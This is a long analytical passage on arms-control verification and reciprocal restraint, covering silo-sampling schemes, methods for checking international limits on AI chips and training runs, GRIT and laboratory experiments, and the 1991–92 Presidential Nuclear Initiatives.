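Battleships were among the easiest weapons for a rival to check. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) cites the British Admiralty's view in 1921 that it would soon hear from one source or another if a rival began to build one. Battleships were huge and stood in open yards, and they took years to finish, so a country that heard about one late could still respond. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s therefore limited large warships without inspections. A navy could hide a small excess in tonnage, but the Admiralty didn't think that mattered much.

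Seismic stations in other countries record the shock from an underground nuclear test within minutes. Analysts then have to work out whether it was an explosion or an earthquake, and with a weak shock they may never be sure. In the early test-ban talks, the United States and Britain wanted to send inspectors to the site in doubtful cases. According to Coe and Vaynman, the Soviet Union replied that compulsory inspections would amount to espionage. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but left out underground tests because the parties could not agree on how to verify a ban.

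A stored warhead sends out no such signal. Satellites can photograph a bunker, its fences and the lorries that come and go, but they can't count what is inside. Russia keeps all warheads not on its long-range missiles at a fairly small number of dedicated sites, so a rival can at least monitor those sites. But a warhead that never went to a known site could stay hidden indefinitely.

Biological weapons are even harder to find. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that some of the lethal agents are microscopic and have several peaceful uses. A satellite photograph of a laboratory therefore proves little, and discovery may depend on someone revealing the programme. The Soviet Union hid an enormous biological weapons programme. Iraq hid most of a smaller one for years after the 1991 Gulf War, despite United Nations inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, it was discovered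 only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, a large building to house them, and a great deal of electricity and cooling. Satellites can photograph the building and its power lines, often during construction, but they can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A training run may last only weeks or months, so it could finish before a rival has worked out what was happening. The developer can copy the finished model's files to another site, so closing the data centre wouldn't undo the breach.

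### Showing compliance without inspectors

A state can volunteer evidence to convince a rival that it is keeping a promise. Patton and Podvig argue that such demonstrative verification should be more formal than a friendly gesture. They want the state to make a clear promise, publish in advance how it will prove compliance, and rely on evidence that anyone can collect, mainly from commercial satellites. Other governments and independent analysts, as well as the rival's intelligence service, can then examine the evidence and challenge the result. Bidgood and Revill advise states to show publicly that they have carried out a measure even if the rival doesn't respond or believe them.

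France dismantled its plants for making bomb material and invited observers to watch. Patton and Podvig consider those visits sufficient proof. Russia had less success in January 2019, when it showed foreign military attachés the 9M729, a missile that the United States said violated the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The dispute was about the missile's range, which the attachés could not determine by looking at it on display. Russia had also chosen what to show them, and Patton and Podvig warn that this leaves voluntary displays open to challenge. They also warn that a rival may decline an invitation to look.

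Their most detailed proposal is meant to withstand such a challenge. In their example, a state has 300 missile silos and promises to keep missiles in at most 100 of them.

1. The state publishes the locations of all 300 silos and draws up a secret, numbered list of the 200 it says are empty.
2. It adds a long random number to each entry on the secret list and runs the result through a hash function, a formula that turns text into a code that nobody can practically turn back. It publishes the 200 codes, so it can't secretly alter the list afterwards.
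3. Every six months, a public source of random numbers picks two entries. Patton and Podvig suggest a service at the University of Chile that draws on earthquake readings and Santiago's public transport data, or the EuroMillions lottery.
4. The state reveals those two entries, and anyone can check them against the codes. A further random choice picks one of the two silos.
5. The next day the state opens that silo. It can leave the lid open long enough for satellites to photograph it, since no state is likely to leave a nuclear missile exposed to the weather. Or it can broadcast the opening live and paint a pattern on the ground that later satellite pictures can confirm.

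Patton and Podvig believe a day is too short to remove a missile from the chosen silo. But they estimate that the work has two stages of at least several hours each, so a shorter gap would be safer.

If the state secretly kept 150 missiles in their silos and listed the 50 extra silos as empty, each draw would have a one in four chance of choosing a loaded silo, and exposing the breach would take two years on average. With only ten extra missiles, the chance would be one in twenty and the average ten years. A state with 50 extra missiles could avoid exposure by unloading them before each draw and reloading them afterwards, but Patton and Podvig doubt that it could do so unnoticed.

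A state that cheated more carefully would list 50 of its empty silos twice. Every silo it opened would then really be empty. Each draw picks two entries instead of one to catch such duplicates, though Patton and Podvig admit that the chance of drawing the same silo twice is small, about 1 in 400 per draw. Having to reveal 40 entries at once would raise the chance to more than four in five, but it would also tell the state's rival that up to 40 particular silos were not worth attacking.

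For stored warheads, Patton and Podvig suggest placing heavy barriers or shipping containers in front of the bunker doors. Rivals could then use radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud, to check whether the barriers had been moved. In a crisis, a government could use this to show that it was not taking warheads out of the bunkers. The method would not cover warheads kept elsewhere. In 2025 Patton and Podvig were still proposing field experiments for both schemes, and they did not yet know whether radar could reliably detect a barrier that had been moved and put back.

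### How proof can expose a state to attack

The silo draw shows on a small scale what Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control, which is that inspectors who check compliance also learn other things, such as where a state's forces are weak. Fear of cheating can't by itself explain why agreements are so rare, they argue, because a state could prove its compliance by letting in enough inspectors. They don't count agreements, but they observe that states, now and in the past, have armed largely free of agreed limits. They call the result a tremendous loss of wealth. The world spent $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, about 2.2 per cent of its output.

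Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. In each round, the secret attempt succeeds with probability λ (lambda). If it fails, the other state notices it with probability τ (tau). The attempt costs k. Keeping the deal saves the two sides S between them, and a state that succeeds in arming ends up G better off than one that gets caught. As before, δ is the weight that a state puts on the next round. If the watching state relies only on its own intelligence, a deal can hold when

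δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is the cheat's potential loss, weighted by the chance that its attempt ends the deal. The deal ends if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapons then become obvious, or if it fails and the other side notices. The right side is the cheat's expected gain minus the cost of trying.

A rival has to watch more closely when a state can acquire a new weapon faster. For example, let δ be 0.9, S be 5, G be 45 and k be 1. If an attempt to acquire the weapon has a 5 per cent chance of success in each round, the rival needs a 19 per cent chance of noticing a failed attempt. If the chance of success is 10 per cent, the rival needs a 64 per cent chance of noticing.

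In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a closed deal relies only on each side's own intelligence. A parallel commitment with no displays or inspections works the same way. When a state's own intelligence isn't good enough, the two sides need an open deal, in which the restrained party lets the other see more. An open deal must also keep the watching state from learning so much that it would do better to attack or rearm than to keep the deal. Sometimes the watching state needs more inspection than the other can safely allow, and then no deal is possible. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

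Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, expects monitoring to be harder to combine with security when forces are small. A rival that learns the positions of 20 missiles out of 1,000 can do little with the information, but one that learns the positions of 20 out of 30 might try to destroy them all.

#### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman tested the argument on three arms races that together account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending in the past two centuries. In the most striking case, Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. To confirm the suspension, inspectors needed access to Saddam's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which concealed the weapons programmes and also protected Saddam. But the United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had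 placed agents in the inspection teams. Iraq obstructed visits to these sites, American officials took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weak evidence of cheating when the state has other secrets to protect.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A factory that made civilian aircraft could soon switch to bombers, so France insisted on inspections. Britain refused because inspectors would discover how low its military stocks had fallen, and France might then doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

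During the Cold War, new monitoring technology helped make arms agreements possible. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but reached the SALT I agreements in 1972, after better satellites let each side count the other's missile silos. Mobile intermediate-range missiles were harder to count because they could move at night. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, but later realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The 1987 treaty on these missiles allowed narrower inspections. American negotiators had devised a factory sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles.

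These cases support the argument but cannot show how often it applies, because Coe and Vaynman chose them for their wide differences, not at random. The 40 per cent figure measures the size of the three arms races, not the share of spending that this problem caused. Governments may also exaggerate the danger of espionage. By the time of the 1987 treaty, Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals opposed inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that political uncertainty at home, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible.

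### When military and civilian uses look alike

Vaynman and Volpe explain why some technologies are harder to control than others. They look at how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If the uses look alike, a rival needs more intrusive inspections. If the technology is widely used, each inspection exposes more unrelated secrets. They rated 24 weapon technologies on both counts and examined how states had tried to control them.

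| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range ballistic missiles: several ways to verify limits | Warships and aircraft: national intelligence or limited inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections that states can tolerate | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: hardly any agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner a "dead zone". Space weapons are a good example, since a net for clearing debris closely resembles one for disabling satellites. Inspection before launch would not help much because, as Patton and Podvig note, an offensive jammer could pass for communications equipment. They suggest that a state publish its satellites' orbits instead. Rivals could then check whether one of those satellites is following another state's, though they might still not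 know what it can do.

The ratings are Vaynman and Volpe's judgements, which leave political causes aside. By the same two tests, AI software belongs in the dead zone. A developer can use the same chips, staff and code to train a permitted model or a forbidden one, and an inspector who could tell the difference might also learn military and commercial secrets. The most advanced AI chips are easier to control because they are physical objects from a narrow supply chain. Proposals for verifying limits on AI therefore focus more on chips than on software.

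### What a rival could check in AI development

The wording of an AI pledge determines how much of it a rival can check. Rivals can use satellite pictures to check a promise not to build another giant data centre. They would find it much harder to check a promise to slow research into better training methods, because a few people can do much of that work on a small number of chips and leave almost no outside trace. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examined how governments could check compliance with agreed limits and concluded that most of the methods needed years of research and development. Physical inspections could start immediately, but only with the monitored country's consent.

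#### Chip counts

A developer can publish how many chips it has and invite outsiders to count them, but it cannot prove on its own that it has no others. To check that, a rival would need to track chips from the factory onwards, which requires the cooperation of chipmakers and their governments. Scher and Thiergart trust chip tracking more than searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to detect.

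Inspectors could count the chips in known data centres and install cameras to make sure none leave. Chips could also report their approximate location by exchanging signals with servers around the world. The delay in a chip's replies would limit how far it could be from each server. The chip would identify itself with a secret digital key, so anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. In late 2024 this method still required new chips or add-on processors, and probably better protection against tampering.

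A chip count misses chips that someone smuggled or stockpiled before tracking began. It also doesn't show what a developer is doing with the chips it has declared. If better algorithms let the developer train the same model on half as many chips, a limit on chips becomes looser each year without anyone breaking it.

#### Data-centre power

A rival can estimate a large site's electricity use from its power lines and cooling equipment without anyone's permission, and a developer can publish its meter readings. Either figure gives a rough idea of how many chips the site can run, but doesn't show what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart think identifying training from power use would be difficult if a government were trying to disguise it, though easier if the verifier could temporarily see the code.

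A developer could also spread one training run over many sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of about 5,000 chips might together carry out a large run, so a country might have to monitor even fairly small data centres. Small experiments would use too little power to stand out.

#### Training records

A developer can keep a record of what its chips did and show that the time unaccounted for is too short for a forbidden run. For instance, 10,000 chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the records account for 7 million of them and a forbidden run would need 1 million, the remaining 200,000 are not enough. But if better algorithms reduce the requirement to 150,000, the same records no longer rule out a forbidden run.

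Anyone can publish such a record, but a rival has no reason to believe it without a check. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the verifier re-run a sample of the recorded work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets. Rivals would have to agree on that data centre and build it, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". The record would also omit any chips the developer had hidden.

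#### Whistleblowers

A company or government can unilaterally promise to protect employees who report a breach, and it can let outsiders interview its staff. Scher and Thiergart expect both measures to be effective, and neither requires new technology. Employees can also reveal things that chip counts and meters cannot detect, such as a new training method, a series of small experiments or a plan to resume racing next year.

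Staff interviews can expose a breach only if someone who knows about it is willing and able to report it. Iraq's biological programme stayed hidden for years until a family quarrel led to a defection. A government that punishes leaks severely will have fewer whistleblowers, so an open country may reveal more than its closed rival. The rival could also suspect that an employee who denies a breach has been told to do so. Interviews are therefore better at exposing a breach than at proving that none has occurred.

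#### Hardware-based guarantees

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee is a proposed secure processor attached to an AI chip. It could record what the chip does or stop it from breaking certain rules, and disable the chip if someone tampered with the device. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) explains that before rivals could trust it, they would have to examine the design together for hidden weaknesses, or each supply a processor and require the two to agree. They would also have to oversee the factories and keep a register of chips. One country can start developing such hardware alone, but a rival would have to be involved before it could trust the hardware.

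Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing about one finished device in every thousand. If someone had compromised 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of them. With 100, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. Testing at this rate might deter a large illegal training run, which would need many altered chips. It wouldn't reliably prevent the theft of a powerful model, which by their account may take only one altered chip.

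The guarantees would also not cover older chips without the secure processor. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to keep looking for hidden stockpiles and accept that small amounts of unregistered computing power would probably remain. Scher and Thiergart thought developers could design and test one version in under two years, then fit it to existing chips. On that estimate, a project that began in November 2024 could have finished testing by late 2026, but fitting the devices and winning a rival's trust would take longer. The system Aarne and Petrie described in April 2025 was still a proposal.

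A simpler device would limit how much data can move between groups of chips. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. They can still answer users' questions, because text takes up little data, but they can't efficiently join a large training run, where chips must constantly exchange much more data. Scher and Thiergart think developers could do this with small changes to existing technology. The verifier would not need to see any code but would need physical access to check that nobody had added faster cables.

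#### Testing the models themselves

A rival checking whether AI capabilities are rising too quickly could test the models directly. Unlike a chip count, a test can detect gains from better algorithms. A secure area on the chip could run the test using only code that both sides had approved, without revealing the model to the tester or the test to the developer. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions of this setup soon, but doubted that existing chips would withstand an attack by a determined government. Methods for testing what a model can do were also immature. The developer could show the rival an older model and withhold its best one, so the two sides would still need a reliable way to find hidden chips.

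## Experiments and statistics: whether concessions are returned

A rival that can verify another state's restraint still has to decide whether to return it. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed GRIT, the scheme of graduated steps mentioned earlier, to persuade rivals to reciprocate. He called it an arms race in reverse. Psychologists have since tested parts of GRIT in the laboratory. Political scientists have surveyed people about promises of restraint and searched decades of news reports for signs that real rivals return each other's concessions.

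### Osgood's procedure

A state that follows GRIT takes a series of conciliatory steps on its own initiative. Each of GRIT's rules guards against a particular way the rival might misread or exploit those steps.

1. The state announces each step in advance and explains that it wants to reduce tension. Otherwise the rival may take the step for weakness or an attempt to save money.
2. It carries out the step on schedule, so that the rival can compare its words with its actions.
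3. It invites a response but does not demand one. The rival can then choose its own way of responding, and does not appear to be giving in.
4. It continues for some time even if the rival does nothing. This makes the message more believable and gives the rival time to reconsider.
5. It takes steps in several different fields. No single part of its defences then becomes too weak, and a wish for cooperation is the only explanation that fits all the steps.
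6. It keeps the means to retaliate. If the rival responds well, the state rewards it with a larger step, and if the rival takes advantage, the state hits back.

In the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), Matthew Bunn explains that each step must be small and reversible enough not to endanger the country, yet large and clear enough to convince the adversary that something has changed. These requirements conflict. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs given earlier, five rounds of unanswered restraint leave a state 5 points worse off than racing would have. If the rival then joins in and twenty rounds remain, the state gains 2 points in each, or 40 in total, so the attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is more than one in eight. Steps a fifth as large reduce the loss to 1 point and the required chance to one in forty, but the rival is less likely to notice or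 believe them.

### In the laboratory

Many of the laboratory tests used a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A volunteer played many rounds against what seemed to be another person, but the experimenter had fixed the opponent's strategy in advance. If groups of volunteers differed only in the strategy they faced, the experimenter could attribute a difference in their cooperation to that strategy.

In *Influence Strategies*, Pruitt, Crocker and Hanes reviewed this research up to the mid-1980s. Several experiments had found tit for tat very effective at getting the other player to cooperate, but its effect depended on the opponent. In 1975 Kuhlman and Marshello compared players with different aims. Tit for tat worked best on those who wanted to earn as much as possible for themselves. Players who also cared about the opponent's earnings cooperated more with someone who always cooperated than with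 someone who played tit for tat, presumably because tit for tat punished them for an occasional lapse. Tit for tat had little effect on players who wanted to finish ahead of the opponent, since mutual cooperation would only have left them level.

Komorita and Esser ran a bargaining experiment, also published in 1975, with four kinds of opponent. Volunteers conceded most to an opponent who conceded whenever they did, less to one who conceded at every opportunity, less still to one who conceded only when they did not, and least to one who never conceded. Unconditional concessions therefore brought something in return, though less than matched ones.

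A strategy can also influence people who only watch it. In a 1984 experiment by McGillicuddy, Pruitt and Syna, volunteers observed a negotiator before bargaining with him. They later conceded more if they had seen him match concessions than if they had seen him concede quickly or hardly at all. They rated the matching negotiator as stronger than the soft one and fairer than the tough one. A state considering whether to join in restraint might learn in the same way from how the participants treat each other.

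#### Getting out of a deadlock

Tit for tat cannot start cooperation once both sides are racing, and some pairs may never reach it. Psychologists built games that more closely resembled an arms race, in which players chose how far to cooperate, for instance by converting missiles. Some pairs were cooperative, some were hostile and others were in between, although every pair faced the same payoffs.

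One remedy is to cooperate unconditionally for a period before switching to tit for tat. Komorita and Mechling tried this in 1967 with up to ten rounds of cooperation, and found that tit for tat then worked better, especially after a longer opening period. Of all these experiments, theirs comes closest to Osgood's fourth rule. Pruitt and colleagues could not say exactly why it worked. The volunteers may have learned how much the other player's cooperation was worth to them, or they may have cooperated in return and then found that the other player rewarded it. The early generosity may also have made them more willing to accept a later punishment.

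Bixenstine and Gaebelein (1971) tried a different remedy, in which the strategist responded slowly to both cooperation and refusal. The strategist retaliated 60 per cent of the time after the other player's first refusal to cooperate, 80 per cent after the second and 100 per cent after the third. The chances of returning to cooperation were likewise 60, 80 and 100 per cent after one, two and three cooperative moves. Volunteers cooperated more with this strategy than with ordinary tit for tat.

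Being slow to forgive matters as much as being slow to retaliate. Suppose a rival races and holds back in alternate rounds, in the prisoner's dilemma where racing alone scores 5. If the strategist retaliates 60 per cent of the time but forgives at once, the rival gets 5 when it races and an average of 1.2 when it holds back. Its overall average is 3.1 a round, slightly more than the 3 it would get from steady restraint. If the strategist is also slow to forgive, the average falls to 2.3, and the rival does better by keeping its word. In the laboratory, too, a strategist who retaliated slowly and forgave quickly did badly.

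The size of the punishment also seems to matter. Pruitt and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Svenn Lindskold in which the most effective punishment was exactly as severe as the offence. In one experiment on retaliation and GRIT, an opponent answered the volunteer's penalty with an equal one, an unequal one or none, and then sent a series of honest promises to cooperate. Volunteers who had received an equal penalty cooperated more at first than those who had received an unequal one, but the difference soon faded, probably because the experimenters had not programmed the opponent to retaliate against volunteers who exploited its promises. An opponent that had not retaliated did not do significantly worse than one that had retaliated equally, so the experiment gives only weak support to the idea that a party must first show that it will retaliate.

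#### Which initiatives get an answer

Pruitt and colleagues report that people were more likely to return a favour when it had plainly been a sacrifice for the giver. This agrees with the theory of costly signals but fits poorly with GRIT, which calls for steps that require little sacrifice and are easy to undo. Pruitt and colleagues suggest that Anwar Sadat, the Egyptian president who flew to Jerusalem in 1977, gained Israeli trust partly because the trip, which he could not take back, lost him support at home and in the Arab world.

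In two sets of experiments in the 1980s, Lindskold and his colleagues found that conciliatory moves also worked better when the person making them said they were meant to bring about mutual cooperation. Players reciprocated more if they expected to deal with the same person again, which fits the theory of repeated games. They returned favours most readily to someone more powerful than themselves, less so to an equal, and least to someone weaker. A powerful person has less need to win goodwill, so his generosity looks more sincere, and he is also harder to exploit.

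Pruitt and colleagues expect people to get more credit for doing something helpful than for not doing something harmful, because an action is easier to notice. If they are right, pledges of restraint start at a disadvantage. A rival can see and respond to the destruction of a missile, but it can't see that a government has decided not to build one unless the government has announced the decision and can show what it had planned.

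The review endorsed Osgood's main rules as sensible, but called the research evidence for them "not substantial at this time". The experiments tested one or two elements of the procedure at a time, so they cannot establish how well the whole procedure works. Volunteers can also see the other player's move at once and know what it is worth. If they trust the wrong person, they lose some points or a little money, and they do not have to persuade a cabinet or an army. They might take a chance on cooperation that no government would take with its country's survival. Laboratory results are therefore more reliable for comparing two strategies than for estimating how often a real rival would respond.

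### Surveys about assurances

Survey experiments replace the game with a news-like scenario, in which researchers vary one detail at random and compare how people react. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) presented a nationally representative sample of Americans with an imaginary dispute with China. They were studying coercion, in which one state demands something of another under threat. The threat gives the target a reason to comply only if the target also believes the challenger's assurance, which is a promise to leave it alone afterwards.

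Cebul and colleagues argue that power makes a state's threats more credible but its assurances less so, because a strong state could easily demand more later. A powerful state therefore needs a reputation for restraint. Their experiment supported both claims. They registered their tests in advance and reported every result, so they did not select only the comparisons that came out well. Patell and Guest suggest two reasons why such a reputation might help. A rival may be more inclined to believe a state with a record of restraint, and a state that values its reputation has more to lose by breaking its word.

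The finding about power seems to contradict the laboratory result that people most readily return favours from the powerful. But the laboratory players were responding to a favour they had already received, whereas the survey respondents had to judge how a state would behave after they had given way. Other states may therefore be more willing to reciprocate a cut that a strong state has already made than to respond to its promise about what it will do later. The difference in results may also come from the methods, since no one has run both tests on the same people.

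Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang used survey experiments to study the effects of threats, the opposite of concessions. They found strong evidence that threats can provoke people and harden their resolve, and some evidence that honour, revenge and concern for reputation explain this. A target may therefore respond with hostility even when it would gain by giving in. A state that retaliates under Osgood's sixth rule risks provoking its rival in the same way, particularly if the rival does not see the retaliation as a response to its own conduct.

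These surveys have two weaknesses as evidence about parallel commitments. The respondents are members of the public, and officials with secret intelligence and long experience of a rival may judge its promises differently. The surveys also test assurances that accompany threats, not pledges that a state offers freely. Quek's experiments on costly signals have the same limitation.

### Decades of diplomatic events

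Researchers who want to know how governments actually behave can use event data. They collect news reports of what one country did to another, from a trade deal to a troop movement, and give each action a score from very hostile to very cooperative. Adding up the scores by week or month produces a series for each direction of a relationship, such as American behaviour towards the Soviet Union. In its simplest form, the statistical model is

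A's behaviour now = constant + r × (A's behaviour last month) + c × (B's behaviour last month)

The number r measures routine, a bureaucracy's tendency to keep doing what it did before, and c measures reciprocity. Suppose that r is 0.6 and c is 0.2, and that B is 10 points friendlier than usual for one month. A becomes 2 points friendlier than usual the next month, then 1.2, then 0.7, and soon returns to normal. If B stays 10 points friendlier every month, A gradually becomes 5 points friendlier than usual and stays there. A single gesture therefore achieves little when routine is strong and reciprocity weak, which is an argument for Osgood's advice to keep making gestures for some time even if the other side does not respond.

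Goldstein and Freeman, in *Three-Way Street* (1990), analysed forty years of relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China. They observe that game theorists, psychologists and statisticians had all given much the same advice, to take cooperative initiatives and then reciprocate. In *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations* (1991) they tried to correct measurement and modelling errors in earlier statistical studies, most of which had also left out China. They found that all three powers behaved with a fairly stable mixture of routine and reciprocity. The links between the three pairs were complex and uneven, so a change in relations between two of the powers could also affect the third. *Great-Power Cooperation Under Conditions of Limited Reciprocity* (1995) built on the 1990 results to model American and Chinese decisions, with each side, as the title indicates, returning only part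 of what it receives.

Rivals can reciprocate hostility as well as cooperation, so reciprocity does not necessarily lead to peace. In *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97*, Goldstein, Pevehouse and colleagues (2001) used computer-coded news reports to study 12 pairs of countries and groups. Nearly all the pairs in prolonged conflict reciprocated, as did most of the others, but reciprocity did not predict which relationships would improve over the long term. Regional states increased their long-term cooperation only where they responded to each other, to the United States, or to both, and many pairs that did respond failed to improve. Only a few cases, including Iraq and Israeli-Palestinian relations, showed clear responses to American actions.

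Event data cannot easily separate reciprocity from a shared cause. If a crisis frightens two governments, each may decide on its own to make concessions. If one acts a month before the other, the model counts the second concession as a response to the first. A government that learns privately of its rival's planned cut may also announce its own cut first, and so appear to have led. An experimenter avoids both problems by deciding what one side does, but the event data come from governments whose security was at stake. Both kinds of study find that rivals respond to each other's behaviour, but that the response is incomplete and depends on who the rival is.

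### Comparing whole arms races

Some scholars compare entire arms races instead of monthly events. *To Arms Control or Not* (2010) examines why the United States and the Soviet Union spent decades seeking limits on nuclear weapons, while Britain and France never negotiated over their navies in the nineteenth century. It considers three explanations: how each side measured its strength against the other's, how good its intelligence was, and whether it connected the arms race with its wider diplomacy. Only the third explained much of the difference. The superpowers treated arms as a central part of their relationship, whereas Britain and France kept naval competition largely separate from their wider diplomacy. But the study covers only two cases, chosen because they differed so sharply, so the real cause could be any of the many other differences between the nineteenth century and the Cold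 War. It also leaves out informal restraint to simplify the comparison.

In their 1985 work on imperfect intelligence, Downs and colleagues drew their examples from arms races that did not lead to war. They cite the political scientist Samuel Huntington's list of eight, which begins with France and England in 1840–1866 and ends with the superpowers' race, then still under way. The list also includes Argentina and Chile in 1890–1902 and Japan and the United States in 1916–1922. Because these examples leave out races that ended in war, they cannot show whether restraint makes war less likely. Even whether a race led to war is debatable, since Huntington dates the end of the Anglo-German naval race to 1912, two years before the countries went to war.

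Downs and colleagues compare how three ways to slow a race would work on rivals with different preferences: unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation. One of their calculations shows why even a peaceful step can lead a rival to build either fewer weapons or more. Suppose a state builds defences that make each of its rival's weapons 10 per cent less effective. The rival now needs about 10 per cent more weapons to achieve any given aim, so each aim costs more. If the higher cost leads it to cut its aims by 15 per cent, it ends up with about 6 per cent fewer weapons, but if it cuts them by only 5 per cent, it builds about 5 per cent more.

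The encyclopedia entry *Arms Race* likewise concludes that different arms races have followed different patterns of incentives, and that no single strategy works on all of them. Kuhlman and Marshello had found the same among individual players. But a government usually does not know which kind of rival it has. Osgood's small opening steps are partly a way to find out, but a rival that ignores the first few may intend to race regardless, or may not yet have decided whether to believe them.

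## Historical cases in which the rival answered

At least four times since 1963, the United States or the Soviet Union has held back without a treaty and the other has done something comparable. Because the rival answered in all four cases, they cannot show how often restraint works, but they do show what each government gave up, why it was willing to, and whether the other side's step made any difference.

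### The exchange of 1991 and 1992

The exchange that began with Bush's broadcast of 27 September 1991 became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. It mainly concerned tactical nuclear weapons, the artillery shells, mines, short-range missiles, depth charges and bombs that armed forces keep for use in or near a battle. No treaty limited them then, and none does now. The three presidents made these pledges:

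| Tactical weapons | Bush, September 1991 | Gorbachev, October 1991 | Yeltsin, January 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells, mines and short-range missiles on land | Destroy all | Destroy all | Destroy all |
| Air defence warheads | No pledge | Store centrally, destroy a "portion" | Destroy half |
| Weapons for ships, attack submarines and naval aircraft | Withdraw all, destroy many, store the rest | Withdraw all, destroy some, store the rest | Destroy a third |
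| Weapons for other aircraft | Cancel one new missile | Withdraw to storage if the United States does too | Destroy half, store the rest if the United States does too |

*The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018) estimates that the United States brought home about 1,700 artillery shells and missile warheads from Europe. The United States destroyed these and another 400 already at home.

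Both sides also changed their long-range forces. Bush took American bombers off alert, along with older missiles that the START treaty of July 1991 would eliminate anyway. He cancelled two mobile missiles and a new short-range missile for bombers. Gorbachev took 503 long-range missiles off alert, promised to go 1,000 warheads below the treaty's limit of 6,000, and announced a one-year halt to nuclear tests.

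On 28 January 1992, a month after the Soviet Union dissolved, Bush ended production of the Peacekeeper missile and of new warheads for submarine missiles, and capped the B-2 bomber at 20 aircraft. Yeltsin answered the next day by ending production of two types of bomber and several cruise missiles. But the Americans kept their most powerful weapons. Bush's plan of the previous September had left Trident submarines alone, and one of them could still destroy the 50 largest Soviet cities within half an hour of launch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Threat Eased, Hardly Ended*.

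Bush moved first, but he took up proposals that Gorbachev had made years earlier, according to the National Security Archive's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016).

#### Private notice before the broadcasts

Gorbachev learned of Bush's plan only hours before the public did. On the morning of 27 September the senior American diplomat in Moscow, James Collins, briefed him and apparently left a written summary. Bush then telephoned Gorbachev, who was cautious but agreed that Bush could publicly express optimism about the Soviet response. Bush also rang Yeltsin, with whom he had never discussed an arms control initiative, and wrote to the main NATO allies. He asked them all for their reactions but left no time for bargaining.

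On 5 October an American delegation reached Moscow at midday, hoping to persuade the Soviet government to respond. The Foreign Ministry handed the delegation's leader a copy of the speech Gorbachev would give that evening. Koch writes that the Soviet answer was quicker and more generous than even the most optimistic American official would have predicted. Like Bush, Gorbachev telephoned the other leader before going on television.

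The private notice may have helped Gorbachev take the speech as a real offer, but it does not by itself explain his answer. He had given President Reagan similarly short notice of his own test halt in 1985, and Reagan declined to match it.

Only Bush's proposals for talks and for a new missile treaty required Soviet agreement, and he could carry out the rest of his initiative alone. Offers that depended on the other side were much less successful. Gorbachev proposed that both countries destroy all their naval tactical weapons and withdraw those assigned to front-line air units. Koch suspects that Gorbachev expected a refusal, since withdrawing the aircraft weapons would have removed the last American nuclear weapons from Europe. Yeltsin offered to end submarine combat patrols and destroy anti-satellite weapons if the United States did the same, but Washington rejected both offers. Bush's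 missile proposal led within a year to the START II treaty, which never took effect.

#### Why both governments were ready

In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow detained Gorbachev for three days in a failed coup. Corin reports in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* that during those days American intelligence noticed "anomalies" in the force that operated the Soviet Union's long-range missiles. Bush and his advisers also worried about the tactical warheads, which were small, easy to move and scattered across republics that might soon become independent. In early September Bush asked for new disarmament proposals, and three weeks later he announced the result without negotiating a treaty, which would have taken far too long.

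Soviet leaders shared the worry. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, describe an attempt by the Popular Front of Azerbaijan, a coalition of opposition groups, to seize nuclear weapons. Corin thinks many American fears after the coup were exaggerated, because the Soviet army had already begun moving tactical weapons out of most republics. But weapons remained in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Koch argues these republics might have refused to hand over warheads that would only enlarge Russia's arsenal. They had less reason to refuse if Moscow had promised to destroy the warheads and the United States was destroying its own. In December 1991 all three promised to return their tactical weapons to Russia by 1 July 1992, and they met the deadline.

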